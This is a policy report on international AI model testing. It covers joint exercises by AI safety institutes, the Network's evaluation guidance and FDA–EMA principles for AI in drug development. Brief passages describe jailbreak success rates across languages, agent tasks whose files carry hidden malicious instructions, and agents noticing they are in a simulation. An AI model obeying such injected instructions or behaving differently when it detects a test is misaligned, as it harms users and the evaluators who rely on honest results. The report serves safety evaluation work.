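In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. They used these benchmarks anyway because they wanted to study the process of joint testing.

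One benchmark consisted of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute measured 96.4% accuracy and the British 94.8%, but Singapore's measured 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and records and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

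The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included some questions whose answers were not in the text, to see whether the model would invent them. Scores combine precision and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100. Britain and Singapore both gave the model basic instructions. It scored 73.3 in Britain's test, which included no examples, and 77.5 in Singapore's, which included four. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions for this benchmark, and it scored 82.7.

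Technical differences that shared code could remove caused Singapore's low mathematics score. The gap in reading scores came from a choice about how much help to give the model, which the institutes could settle only by agreeing on what they wanted to measure.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers had given it examples of reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

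### The second exercise: safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for a February 2025 meeting in Paris. The US did not take part in the exercise. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), first appeared in June 2025.

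The members tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though it used only some of the prompts in some languages. A third model, the judge, rated each answer as acceptable or not. Human annotators then checked the ratings and overruled those they disagreed with.

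On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japan's run, 63.7% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

The judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These disagreements were most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

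A low disagreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. Japan published detailed results for 400 prompts. For one model, humans rejected 81 answers, and the judge accepted 40 of those, or about half. The judge also accepted every answer that the humans accepted, so the two disagreed about acceptability in only 10% of cases. For the other model, the judge accepted 19 of the 30 answers that humans rejected. Testers can use such a judge to find some unacceptable answers, but not to establish that few remain.

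The human verdicts were also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, and the annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. The verdicts also depended on national law. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations was invalid. Two institutes can therefore understand the same answer correctly and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

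The exercise has had some influence on industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cites the report in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

### The third exercise: agents

In July 2025, members published a test of AI agents. Neither the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), nor *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the US as a participant, though the testers used CAISI's publicly available code for one set of hacking challenges. The US therefore seems to have taken part in only the first of the three exercises. The reports do not explain why, but the American institute's change of mission in 2025 may have contributed.

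Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent had to notice a risk on its own, for instance when a user asked it to publish a list of tweets and one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real effects.

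One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. The pass rate measures competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it did harm, refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

In Canada's Farsi tests, the agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better than they did in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

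Two AI judges graded the agents' actions. One disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases on average (15% to 36%, depending on the language), and the other in about 28% (23% to 41%), according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges mistook this for a harmless request. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human annotators failed the agent for going along with part of the request, but some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The judges were more lenient than the humans in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin.

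The UK led the work on hacking, in which UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two other models ten attempts at each challenge, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text that a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), hardly raised its score. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse. The full report is inconsistent about which one. Its detailed analysis and scores indicate "Model E", but its closing list of lessons and UK AISI's summary both name "Model F". This error does little harm because the study doesn't identify the models, but a similar one could matter in evidence for a regulator.

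The testers also found faults in their own set-up. Using a keyword search, they found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One prompt referred to a file named "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another challenge, the test environment could not reach a file on the internet, and both models failed every time. Faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, so a dangerous model could appear safe.

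### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego. They renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK its coordinator (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). The US had been the first chair. As coordinator, the UK leads the work of turning members' experience into written advice. Nothing in the published descriptions of the role suggests that it can instruct the other members.

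The new name fits the joint exercises fairly well, since all three were mainly about methods. It also lets governments explain the same work in different ways. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stressed public trust, according to UKTN's *AI safety institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The US government wants the Network to develop practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

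### Points of agreement and open questions

In February 2026, the Network published eight points on which its members agreed. In shortened form, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them as follows:

1. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
2. They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the test.
3. They should aim for the model's best performance or its performance in normal use, depending on the purpose.
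4. They should check the quality of their work, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and, where possible, apply outside the test.
8. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

The pilot's different scores illustrate why the second and third points matter, and the second exercise supports the last point. However, members had not agreed whether each test needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should prioritise, which information to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone.

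Three members published their own answers in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone cause harm, such as data on biological weapons. France advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. No member published a separate paper on the questions about risk models and report templates.

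### The best practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models. It covers tests that use existing benchmarks and rely on software, often another AI model, to grade the answers.

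The Network relied heavily on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. CAISI asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 and intends it for voluntary use, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The US thus strongly influenced the common method, even though it seems to have missed two of the three exercises.

An evaluator following the Network's advice would take six steps to test whether a model could help criminals break into company networks.

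1. **Define the objective and the thing measured.** The objective here is to assess the risk of misuse. The evaluator then defines the specific ability to measure, such as finding and exploiting known flaws in web servers without human help, and states what this leaves out, such as tricking employees into revealing passwords.

2. **Choose a benchmark.** The evaluator reads some of the tasks to see what they really measure. If every good model solves nearly all of them, the benchmark can't distinguish between models. If the answers are public, a model may have learned them in training.

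3. **Fix the protocol.** This is the full procedure, including the wording of prompts, how the evaluator queries the model and how software scores the answers. It should allow fair comparisons and resemble real use as far as the budget permits.

4. **Elicit capability.** The evaluator tries different prompts and settings to draw out what the model can do. Choosing the best prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score would inflate the result. The Network therefore suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score.

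5. **Run the test and keep records.** The evaluator starts with small runs to catch errors. The records should include the model's full inputs and outputs, its version, the company that hosted it, the test code and all settings.

6. **Debug.** The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failed or odd attempts. The model may have misunderstood an instruction, looked up the answers online or noticed that it was in a test. If an AI judge graded the answers, humans should check a representative sample.

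The Network also wants evaluators to report uncertainty. A separate NIST paper, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 frontier models to show that a statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

### An invented example: 28% or 57%

Two institutes can follow most of this advice and still report very different scores. Suppose both test the same model on the same 50 hacking challenges. The model always solves 10 and never solves another 20. On any one attempt, it has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 20 with a basic prompt, and a 40% chance with a better prompt that explains the tools and the answer format.

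One institute allows a single attempt, while the other allows five and counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With the basic prompt, p is 0.2, so the chance of solving a challenge in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The model would then solve, on average, about 13.4 of the 20 uncertain challenges, as well as the 10 it always solves.

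| Expected score | One attempt | Five attempts, best result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 28% | 47% |
| Better prompt | 36% | 57% |

An institute that used the basic prompt and one attempt would report 28%, while one that used the better prompt and five attempts would report 57%. Both scores could be correct. The lower one estimates how often the model succeeds on the first try with little help, while the higher one is more relevant to a patient attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked.

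Repeated attempts can have a large effect in practice too. In the third joint exercise, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 challenges in the easier set, and the other model did so for 45.

The Network would always keep the scoring criteria and the grader constant when comparing results. Prompts and other settings that affect the model's output could vary with the purpose of the test. The institutes would keep these settings the same to compare a prompt's effect on different models, but they could adapt the prompt to each model to find the most it could do, because a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance.

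The Network does not set a number of attempts or a rule for combining their results. Evaluators should choose both based on what they are measuring, and record their choices. To compare their scores, the two institutes would have to agree on both points, or at least each report results for one attempt and for five.

Splitting tasks as the Network advises also leaves small benchmarks with few tasks for the final score. An institute that used 3 of the 50 challenges for first experiments and 35 for tuning would have only 12 left. With one attempt at each, a score of 28% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb.

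### What the document leaves out

The Network does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes uplift studies with human users and tests of safeguards, agents, specialist expertise and "propensities" (how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do).

The advice therefore covers the kind of test in the 2024 pilot better than the harder tests that followed, which examined safeguards in the second exercise and agents in the third. Many of the recommendations still apply to agents, but evaluators also have to decide which tools to give them and how to isolate the test environment. Faults in these areas distorted some of the hacking results. The Network plans to work on agents next.

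These gaps also matter for the most severe risks. A benchmark can measure how well a model answers questions about biology, but a model that answers them well may still be of little practical help to someone making a weapon. Evaluators need an uplift study or expert assessment to investigate how much it would help.

### Use as evidence of compliance

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that the result is not due to a flaw in the test, that it holds outside the test, and that others can obtain it again.

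The Network mentions these requirements in a footnote, and much of its advice addresses them:

| Requirement | Relevant advice | Problem in the joint exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Keep tuning tasks separate, read transcripts, check AI judges against humans | A wrong file name caused attempts to fail |
| External validity | Use realistic prompts and conditions, report signs that the model recognised a test | Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation |
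| Reproducibility | Record the model version, settings and code, and keep full logs | Different ways of extracting answers changed the mathematics score |

If a developer hires an outside evaluator that follows the Network's advice, the developer could give the evaluator's report and logs to the AI Office as part of its evidence that it has assessed a risk properly. Officials could, for example, rerun part of the test or check whether the evaluator had tuned the prompts on separate tasks. They would probably be familiar with the method, since the EU belongs to the Network. The developer could also show the report to CAISI or UK AISI.

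The AI Office would not have to accept the report, however, because the Network's document is only advice. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not give a developer a presumption of conformity. It also leaves out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, although the AI Act requires this of developers of models with systemic risk.

### Agreed tests without agreed thresholds

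The case for cooperating on measurement is that governments can do it without agreeing on regulation. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that standardised evaluations could support both voluntary and mandatory systems and make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders.

The Network's history partly supports this view. Its members kept working together after the US administration and its AI policy changed, and their advice has since become more detailed. But the US seems to have been absent from two of the three exercises, and NIST has said that CAISI will use the Network to advocate for American interests. The members may also have kept working on measurement because it commits their governments to little.

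The main objection is that a test result does not determine what anyone should do about it. In the invented example, the American, British and European institutes could agree that the model solves 57% of the challenges in five attempts. One government might want the developer to delay release, another might ask for stronger safeguards, and a third might do nothing. The Network has no common threshold for any of these decisions, and its members have not even agreed whether a test needs a risk model to connect the score to possible harm.

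This objection is correct about decisions, but a common method is more valuable than it implies. A threshold is of little use until testers can measure the same thing in the same way. If a government set a limit of 50%, the model in the example would pass or fail depending on which institute tested it.

Governments can also share evidence without setting identical thresholds. The FDA and the EMA can use the same factory inspection report and still decide separately whether to approve a drug. Similarly, a developer could pay for one set of tests and submit the results to several authorities, each with its own limit. This would spare the developer repeat tests only if the authorities agreed in advance to accept the results, which the Network's members have not done.

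## January 2026: the US and EU drug regulators agree on ten principles

On 14 January 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten principles for companies that use AI to develop, make or monitor medicines. The principles are short, general and not legally binding. Each side also has more detailed advice, but much of it is still in draft. A company that wants both agencies to accept evidence from the same model therefore has to plan using guidance that may change.

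### From a meeting in 2024 to a joint text

FDA and EU officials held a bilateral meeting in April 2024, the same month the Trade and Technology Council met for the last time. Unlike the council, their work on AI in medicines survived the change of government in Washington. EMA traces the principles to the bilateral meeting, while FDA (2026) mentions only "several months of collaboration", so most of the drafting probably came well after it. Fifteen representatives of the EU's medicines regulators supported the work, according to EMA (2026). Olivér Várhelyi, the European commissioner for health, called the result "a first step of a renewed EU-US cooperation" on new medical technologies, as European Biotechnology's *EMA and FDA join forces* reported.

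EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a drug's life cycle, from laboratory and animal studies through clinical trials and manufacturing to safety monitoring after approval. It applies to human and veterinary medicines. The principles cover a model that predicts whether a compound is toxic and a camera system that inspects vials on a production line, but not a chatbot that helps staff write emails, because it produces no evidence about a drug.

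Bleifer (2026) points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the document is not formal guidance for industry. In *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the law firm Osborne Clarke still expects it to influence what both agencies look for in applications. Neither agency promised to accept the other's assessment of a model.

### What the principles ask for

The last column of the table gives examples of documents a company could prepare to show that it follows each principle. The agencies do not prescribe any documents. The numbering follows the original list.

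| Group | Principle | What a company could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risk | 4. Clear context of use | A statement of the model's role and scope, and the reason for using it |
| | 2. Risk-based approach | A risk rating, with testing and oversight in proportion to it |
| | 1. Human-centric by design | An account of how the model could affect patients and who can overrule it |
| Rules and people | 3. Adherence to standards | A list of the legal, technical, ethical and security requirements that apply, with evidence of compliance |
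| | 5. Multidisciplinary expertise | A record of which AI and medical experts took part at each stage |
| Data and model | 6. Data governance and documentation | A traceable history of the data, including every processing step and analytical decision, and a privacy plan |
| | 7. Model design and development practices | A design file that justifies the choice of data and type of model |
| Performance and use | 8. Risk-based performance assessment | A test report on the complete system, including the people who use it |
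| | 9. Life cycle management | A schedule for monitoring and re-evaluation, and a procedure for handling faults |
| | 10. Clear, essential information | A plain-language summary of the model's purpose, performance, limits and updates |

Most of the other decisions depend on the context of use, meaning the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering a regulatory question. For example, a company with a model that reads liver scans could use it to find patients for a trial or to measure whether the drug worked. A mistake in the first role might slow down recruitment, but a mistake in the second could make a useless drug look effective. An error rate that is acceptable for finding patients could therefore be too high for measuring the drug's effect.

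The principles on standards and data both refer to GxP, the drug industry's good-practice rules for laboratories, clinical trials and manufacturing. Much of GxP is already binding in both the US and the EU, so a company that cannot trace where its trial data came from may be breaking the law regardless of the joint principles.

Traceability matters because a reviewer cannot see a bias that an analyst introduced but did not record. If an analyst drops every patient with a missing blood test, and the sickest patients missed the most tests, the model will learn from an unusually healthy group. A reviewer could not tell this from the final accuracy figure.

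The agencies say developers should consider explainability together with predictive performance, but they do not require developers to use a model that people can interpret.

The list closely resembles the principles for machine learning in medical devices, as Al-Faruque (2026) noted in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. Joe Franklin, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, told Al-Faruque that the document affirms many considerations companies are already building into their AI governance. If so, it will change little at well-prepared companies and may be more useful to smaller ones that are only starting to write their procedures.

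### The FDA's seven steps

In 2025, a year before the joint principles, the FDA published a much more detailed draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It describes how a sponsor (the company responsible for a trial or application) can establish a model's "credibility", meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The FDA borrowed the main concepts from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices.

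The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also leaves out AI that only makes a company more efficient, for instance by helping to write an application, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

One of the FDA's two hypothetical examples is a factory that fills vials with an injectable medicine, Drug B. The manufacturer wants a camera system with AI to check the fill level of every vial. It would go through these steps:

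1. **Define the question.** Do vials of Drug B contain the specified volume?
2. **Define the context of use.** The model analyses images of all the vials and flags deviations. Staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model does not decide alone whether a batch can leave the factory.
3. **Assess the model risk.** The manufacturer rates how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
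4. **Write a plan.** This describes the model, its data, its training and how the manufacturer will test it. Test data should be independent of the data used in development, and every performance estimate needs a confidence interval.
5. **Carry out the plan**, ideally after discussing it with the FDA.
6. **Document the results** in a report, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate** for its context of use.

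The third step, assessing model risk, determines how much work the other steps involve. Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence. Consequence is the severity and probability of the harm that a wrong answer to the question could cause. The company rates consequence without considering the model's role.

For Drug B, the consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to a medication error. The influence is low because the factory also measures samples separately, and the FDA rates the overall risk as medium. If the factory stopped measuring samples, the influence would rise, and so would the risk, even though the software would be the same.

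The FDA may request very little of the information listed under the fourth step for a low-risk model, but all of it and more for a high-risk one. The request can include the model's architecture, how the company selected the inputs, how people labelled the data, and any pre-trained model the company built on.

If a model fails at the seventh step, the sponsor can still reduce its influence by adding other evidence, test it more rigorously, train it on more data, add safeguards or try another type of model. The sponsor can also narrow or abandon the context of use.

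This guidance would not be binding even when final, and a sponsor could use a different approach that satisfies the law. The FDA had received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and was still reviewing them in June 2026, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. No final version seems to have appeared since.

Changes at the top of the agency have added to the uncertainty. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. The FDA's drug centre has lengthened its list of planned guidance, though it does not have to follow the list. In February, it added a document on AI and quality in drug manufacturing, according to RAPS's *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance*. In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported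 in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the centre had added a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical studies.

### The EMA's reflection paper

The EMA finalised its main text on AI in September 2024, after reviewing 1,342 comments, according to Citeline's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments*. It is a reflection paper, which sets out the agency's current thinking on a subject still too new for a full guideline.

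The paper singles out two kinds of AI use for closer attention. Uses with "high patient risk" can affect patients' safety, as when a model picks their doses. Uses with "high regulatory impact" can strongly affect the evidence behind a regulator's decision. A model that measures a trial's main outcome could fall into this second group even if it never influences anyone's treatment. Drug discovery usually carries little risk for patients, because a bad candidate should fail in later studies.

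The EMA's two labels partly overlap with the FDA's two factors, but only the FDA separately assesses how much a decision depends on the model. A sponsor can use the same facts for both agencies, but it cannot directly convert a "medium" FDA rating into an EMA label.

The EMA's position on explainability also goes further than the joint principles. The agency prefers models that people can interpret, and accepts a "black box" if the developer shows that interpretable models do not perform well enough. A developer that wants to use a black box therefore has to compare it with interpretable models and report the results.

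The EMA does not accept models that keep learning during pivotal trials, the large late-stage trials that provide the main evidence for approval. The developer should first test the model on newly collected data from a representative setting. It should then freeze and document the model and the data processing steps before anyone opens the trial data for analysis. Otherwise, analysts could adjust the model until the drug looked effective. The EMA is more flexible about safety monitoring after approval, where a model that sorts side-effect reports may keep learning under the company's supervision.

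### Annex 22 and other European guidance

In July 2025, the EU proposed Annex 22, the first part of its manufacturing guide devoted to AI. Inspectors use the guide to judge drug factories, so the annex would have more practical force than a reflection paper.

The draft covers critical tasks, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A manufacturer would have to define the model's intended use, set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, test the model on independent data and monitor it in operation. The draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. The camera system for Drug B could meet both conditions if the manufacturer froze it after training. Large language models typically cannot meet both, and the draft says manufacturers should not use them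 for critical tasks.

This exclusion became the main point of dispute. Many commenters wanted regulators to judge systems by risk and intended use instead of banning particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the EMA was reassessing the exclusion and had scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice. A complete ban would be easy for inspectors to apply, but it would treat a language model whose every output a chemist checks the same as one that releases batches on its own. The FDA's approach would distinguish between the two by model influence.

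Annex 22 was still a draft on 19 October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The other European texts are at an earlier stage:

| Subject | Position in 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (Annex 22) | Revision after about 1,300 comments | Final text to the European Commission, with a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Clinical development | Scoping, with a concept paper in preparation | Guidance in 2027 |
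| Safety monitoring | Survey of interested parties in May | Consultation on a draft in spring 2027 |
| Glossary of AI terms, with the FDA | Joint drafting | Publication expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The target for Annex 22 comes from the inspectors' work plan, which the software company Scilife cites. The dates for the other three come from the EMA's (2026) notes on a June meeting with industry. The EU therefore seems to have issued no final, detailed guidance on AI in medicines since the joint principles appeared. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require the EMA to write such guidance for every stage from preclinical research to monitoring after approval.

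The glossary may be harder to finish than it looked in January. The two agencies are mapping the terms each uses, and by November the FDA had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its main web page about the technology (FDA, 2026), following the president's order.

### Why the AI Act's high-risk rules seldom apply

Most uses of AI in the life cycle of medicines will not be subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). The Act's text supports this view. Its list of high-risk purposes includes hiring, education and credit scoring, but not drug development. The product laws it lists include the EU's regulations on medical devices (MDR) and in vitro diagnostic devices (IVDR), but not the legislation on medicines.

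The Act also exempts AI that developers create and use solely for scientific research and development. Relying on this exemption alone is risky for companies, because a camera system in a commercial factory is no longer research. But such a system would be high-risk only if it fit one of the two lists.

The main exception is software that is itself a medical device, such as a test that selects patients for an approved drug. A drug company could also use a high-risk system for work unrelated to medicines, such as sorting job applications.

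This makes cooperation on drugs simpler than on devices. Most drug-development models involve no notified body and need no CE mark. Developers submit their evidence to public drug regulators in the US and the EU, which already ask similar questions about it.

### The same trial model before both regulators

In the FDA's other example, a sponsor wants to use a model to decide which trial participants need to stay in hospital. The drug, called Drug A, can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours under observation after a dose, although some turned out to have little risk. The model would predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and those with a low risk could go home.

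The FDA rates the model's influence as high, because nothing else determines who stays. The consequence of an error is also high, because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly. The model risk is therefore high. The EMA would presumably see high patient risk for the same reason.

The FDA's example ends here, and the numbers from this point on are invented. Suppose that the next trial is pivotal and takes place in both American and European hospitals, and that 20 of the 1,000 participants in the earlier trials had the reaction. In a test on these 1,000 participants, the model classifies 600 as low-risk, including 2 of the 20 who had the reaction.

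The sponsor could report that 99.7% of the people the model would have sent home had no reaction. But the reaction is rare, so 98% of 600 people chosen at random would be expected to have none. The model missed 2 of the 20 reactions, or 10%, and a reviewer in either market would want to see that figure and its uncertainty.

Collecting enough evidence could be difficult. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 low-risk participants will have the reaction. The sponsor would need data from about 1,500 low-risk participants, even if none of them had the reaction. If the risk were exactly 1 in 500, the chance of seeing no reactions among 1,500 people would be 0.998^1500, or about 5%. Few sponsors have that many participants before a pivotal trial.

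The sponsor might do better to reduce the model's influence, for example by having a doctor examine everyone the model classifies as low-risk and decide whether to keep them in hospital. A wrong decision would still have serious consequences, but the decision would no longer depend on the model alone. The sponsor would then have to test the doctor and the model together, in case doctors tend to approve whatever the model suggests.

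Much of the file could serve both regulators:

| Part of the file | Can the sponsor reuse it? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Question and context of use | Yes | Little, if the trial is the same |
| History of the data and description of the model | Yes | The EMA may also want a comparison with a more interpretable model |
| Risk assessment | Partly | The FDA combines influence and consequence; the EMA looks at patient risk and regulatory impact |
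| Test on independent data | Partly | The FDA's draft accepts data from a different trial; the EMA wants newly collected data before a pivotal trial |
| Rules for changing the model | Partly | The EMA rules out learning during a pivotal trial; the FDA's draft has no such general rule |
| Evidence on representative patients | Partly | Each regulator may ask about patients and laboratories in its own market |

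The difference over freezing the model is smaller in practice than on paper. The FDA notes that it typically assesses AI on "locked data" and on what a model produced at a given point in time. Its advice on models that change over time mainly concerns manufacturing. An American reviewer might well object to a high-risk model that changed halfway through a trial, but the draft leaves that to discussion. The sponsor can satisfy both agencies by freezing the model, so the whole trial would follow the stricter European position. The sponsor could not then use what it learned from the first few hundred participants to improve the model for the rest.

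The sponsor could also design one test for both agencies. In an earlier trial, it could run the frozen model in the background but keep every participant for 24 hours, so that no one would go home because of an untested model. Staff would then compare the predictions with what happened. The results would be new, as the EMA wants, and independent of the development data, as the FDA wants.

Both agencies would probably raise another problem that neither the principles nor the seven steps settle. Hospital staff may notice mild reactions that people at home do not report. If most participants go home, Drug A could appear safer than it did in earlier trials simply because fewer people were watching. The sponsor would need to follow up with both groups in the same way, such as through scheduled calls and blood tests.

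The file would also go to different bodies in the US and the EU. In the US, the FDA reviews both the trial plan and the later application to sell the drug. In the EU, national authorities and ethics committees authorise the trial, and the EMA evaluates the results when the company applies for approval. The EMA can give scientific advice beforehand, but a national authority could still object to sending participants home. At the June meeting, industry and regulators discussed whether the planned European guidance should cover both stages.

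Finally, the model might count as a medical device. The FDA warns of this possibility but leaves the question outside the scope of its draft. If EU authorities classified the software as a device, the sponsor would also have to comply with European device law. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk purpose, but people who receive a planned dose in a trial are not emergency patients.

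### How much work the principles save

The principles could save Drug A's sponsor some work by letting it write one description of the context of use, keep one history of the data and train its American and European staff in the same procedures. If the two agencies had published conflicting lists, the sponsor might have had to document the same model twice from the start.

A comment in European Biotechnology said the common text boosts investors' confidence by signalling that AI programmes meet internationally recognised expectations. But nobody certifies that a company follows the principles, so an investor would still have to look at the evidence behind a particular model.

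Industry representatives told the EMA in February that they needed practical guidance beyond high-level principles, including templates, checklists and examples of acceptable evidence. They also wanted to know which uses of generative AI would be acceptable in applications. The regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be possible because so much depends on context, and that responsibility lies with the companies.

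Both sides have a point. No general rule could set the right error rate for both Drug A and the vials of Drug B. But two reviewers could follow all ten principles and still disagree on whether a risk of 1 in 500 is low enough to send someone home, and the sponsor might have to run a new study as a result. Worked examples with numbers would help companies without imposing one threshold on every model. The FDA's own examples stop at the third step, before the evidence that a reviewer would have to judge.

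Submission counts provide little evidence either way. When the FDA announced its draft in January 2025, it had seen more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. An official later put the figure for the drug centre at over 800, most of them for cancer drugs, according to RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. Companies were therefore using AI in applications long before the principles existed, but these totals don't show how often reviewers questioned a model or rejected its results.

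In Europe, EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists new discussions with companies about using AI to predict patients' outcomes, select trial participants, measure results and simulate trials. Most took place in early, informal meetings rather than formal advice procedures, so many of these models have probably not yet faced a full review.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe fatty liver disease. The EMA accepted it for this use in March 2025, and the FDA did so in December after a separate procedure. The agencies' standards were therefore already compatible enough for one tool to pass both, at least where a pathologist remains responsible for the result. Both decisions came before the joint principles, so the case is not evidence that the principles save developers work.

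Direct contact between the agencies may save more. An existing programme lets a company ask the FDA and the EMA for scientific advice in parallel, although each gives its own answer. The agencies' specialists in manufacturing technology also work together on guidance and, when relevant, on meetings with applicants. Drug A's sponsor could use parallel advice to find out before the trial whether both agencies would accept its background test. That would help the sponsor more than a general statement that validation should be proportionate to risk.

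Work on the European guidance on clinical development has barely started, so it offers another opportunity for alignment. Participants at the June meeting stressed the importance of aligning it with the FDA's draft and with ICH M15, an international guideline on the use of models in drug development. If the EMA adopted the concepts of influence and consequence, a sponsor could write a single risk assessment for both markets. But the FDA could still change those concepts before it completes its guidance, so the EMA may have to choose between waiting for the final text and following a draft.

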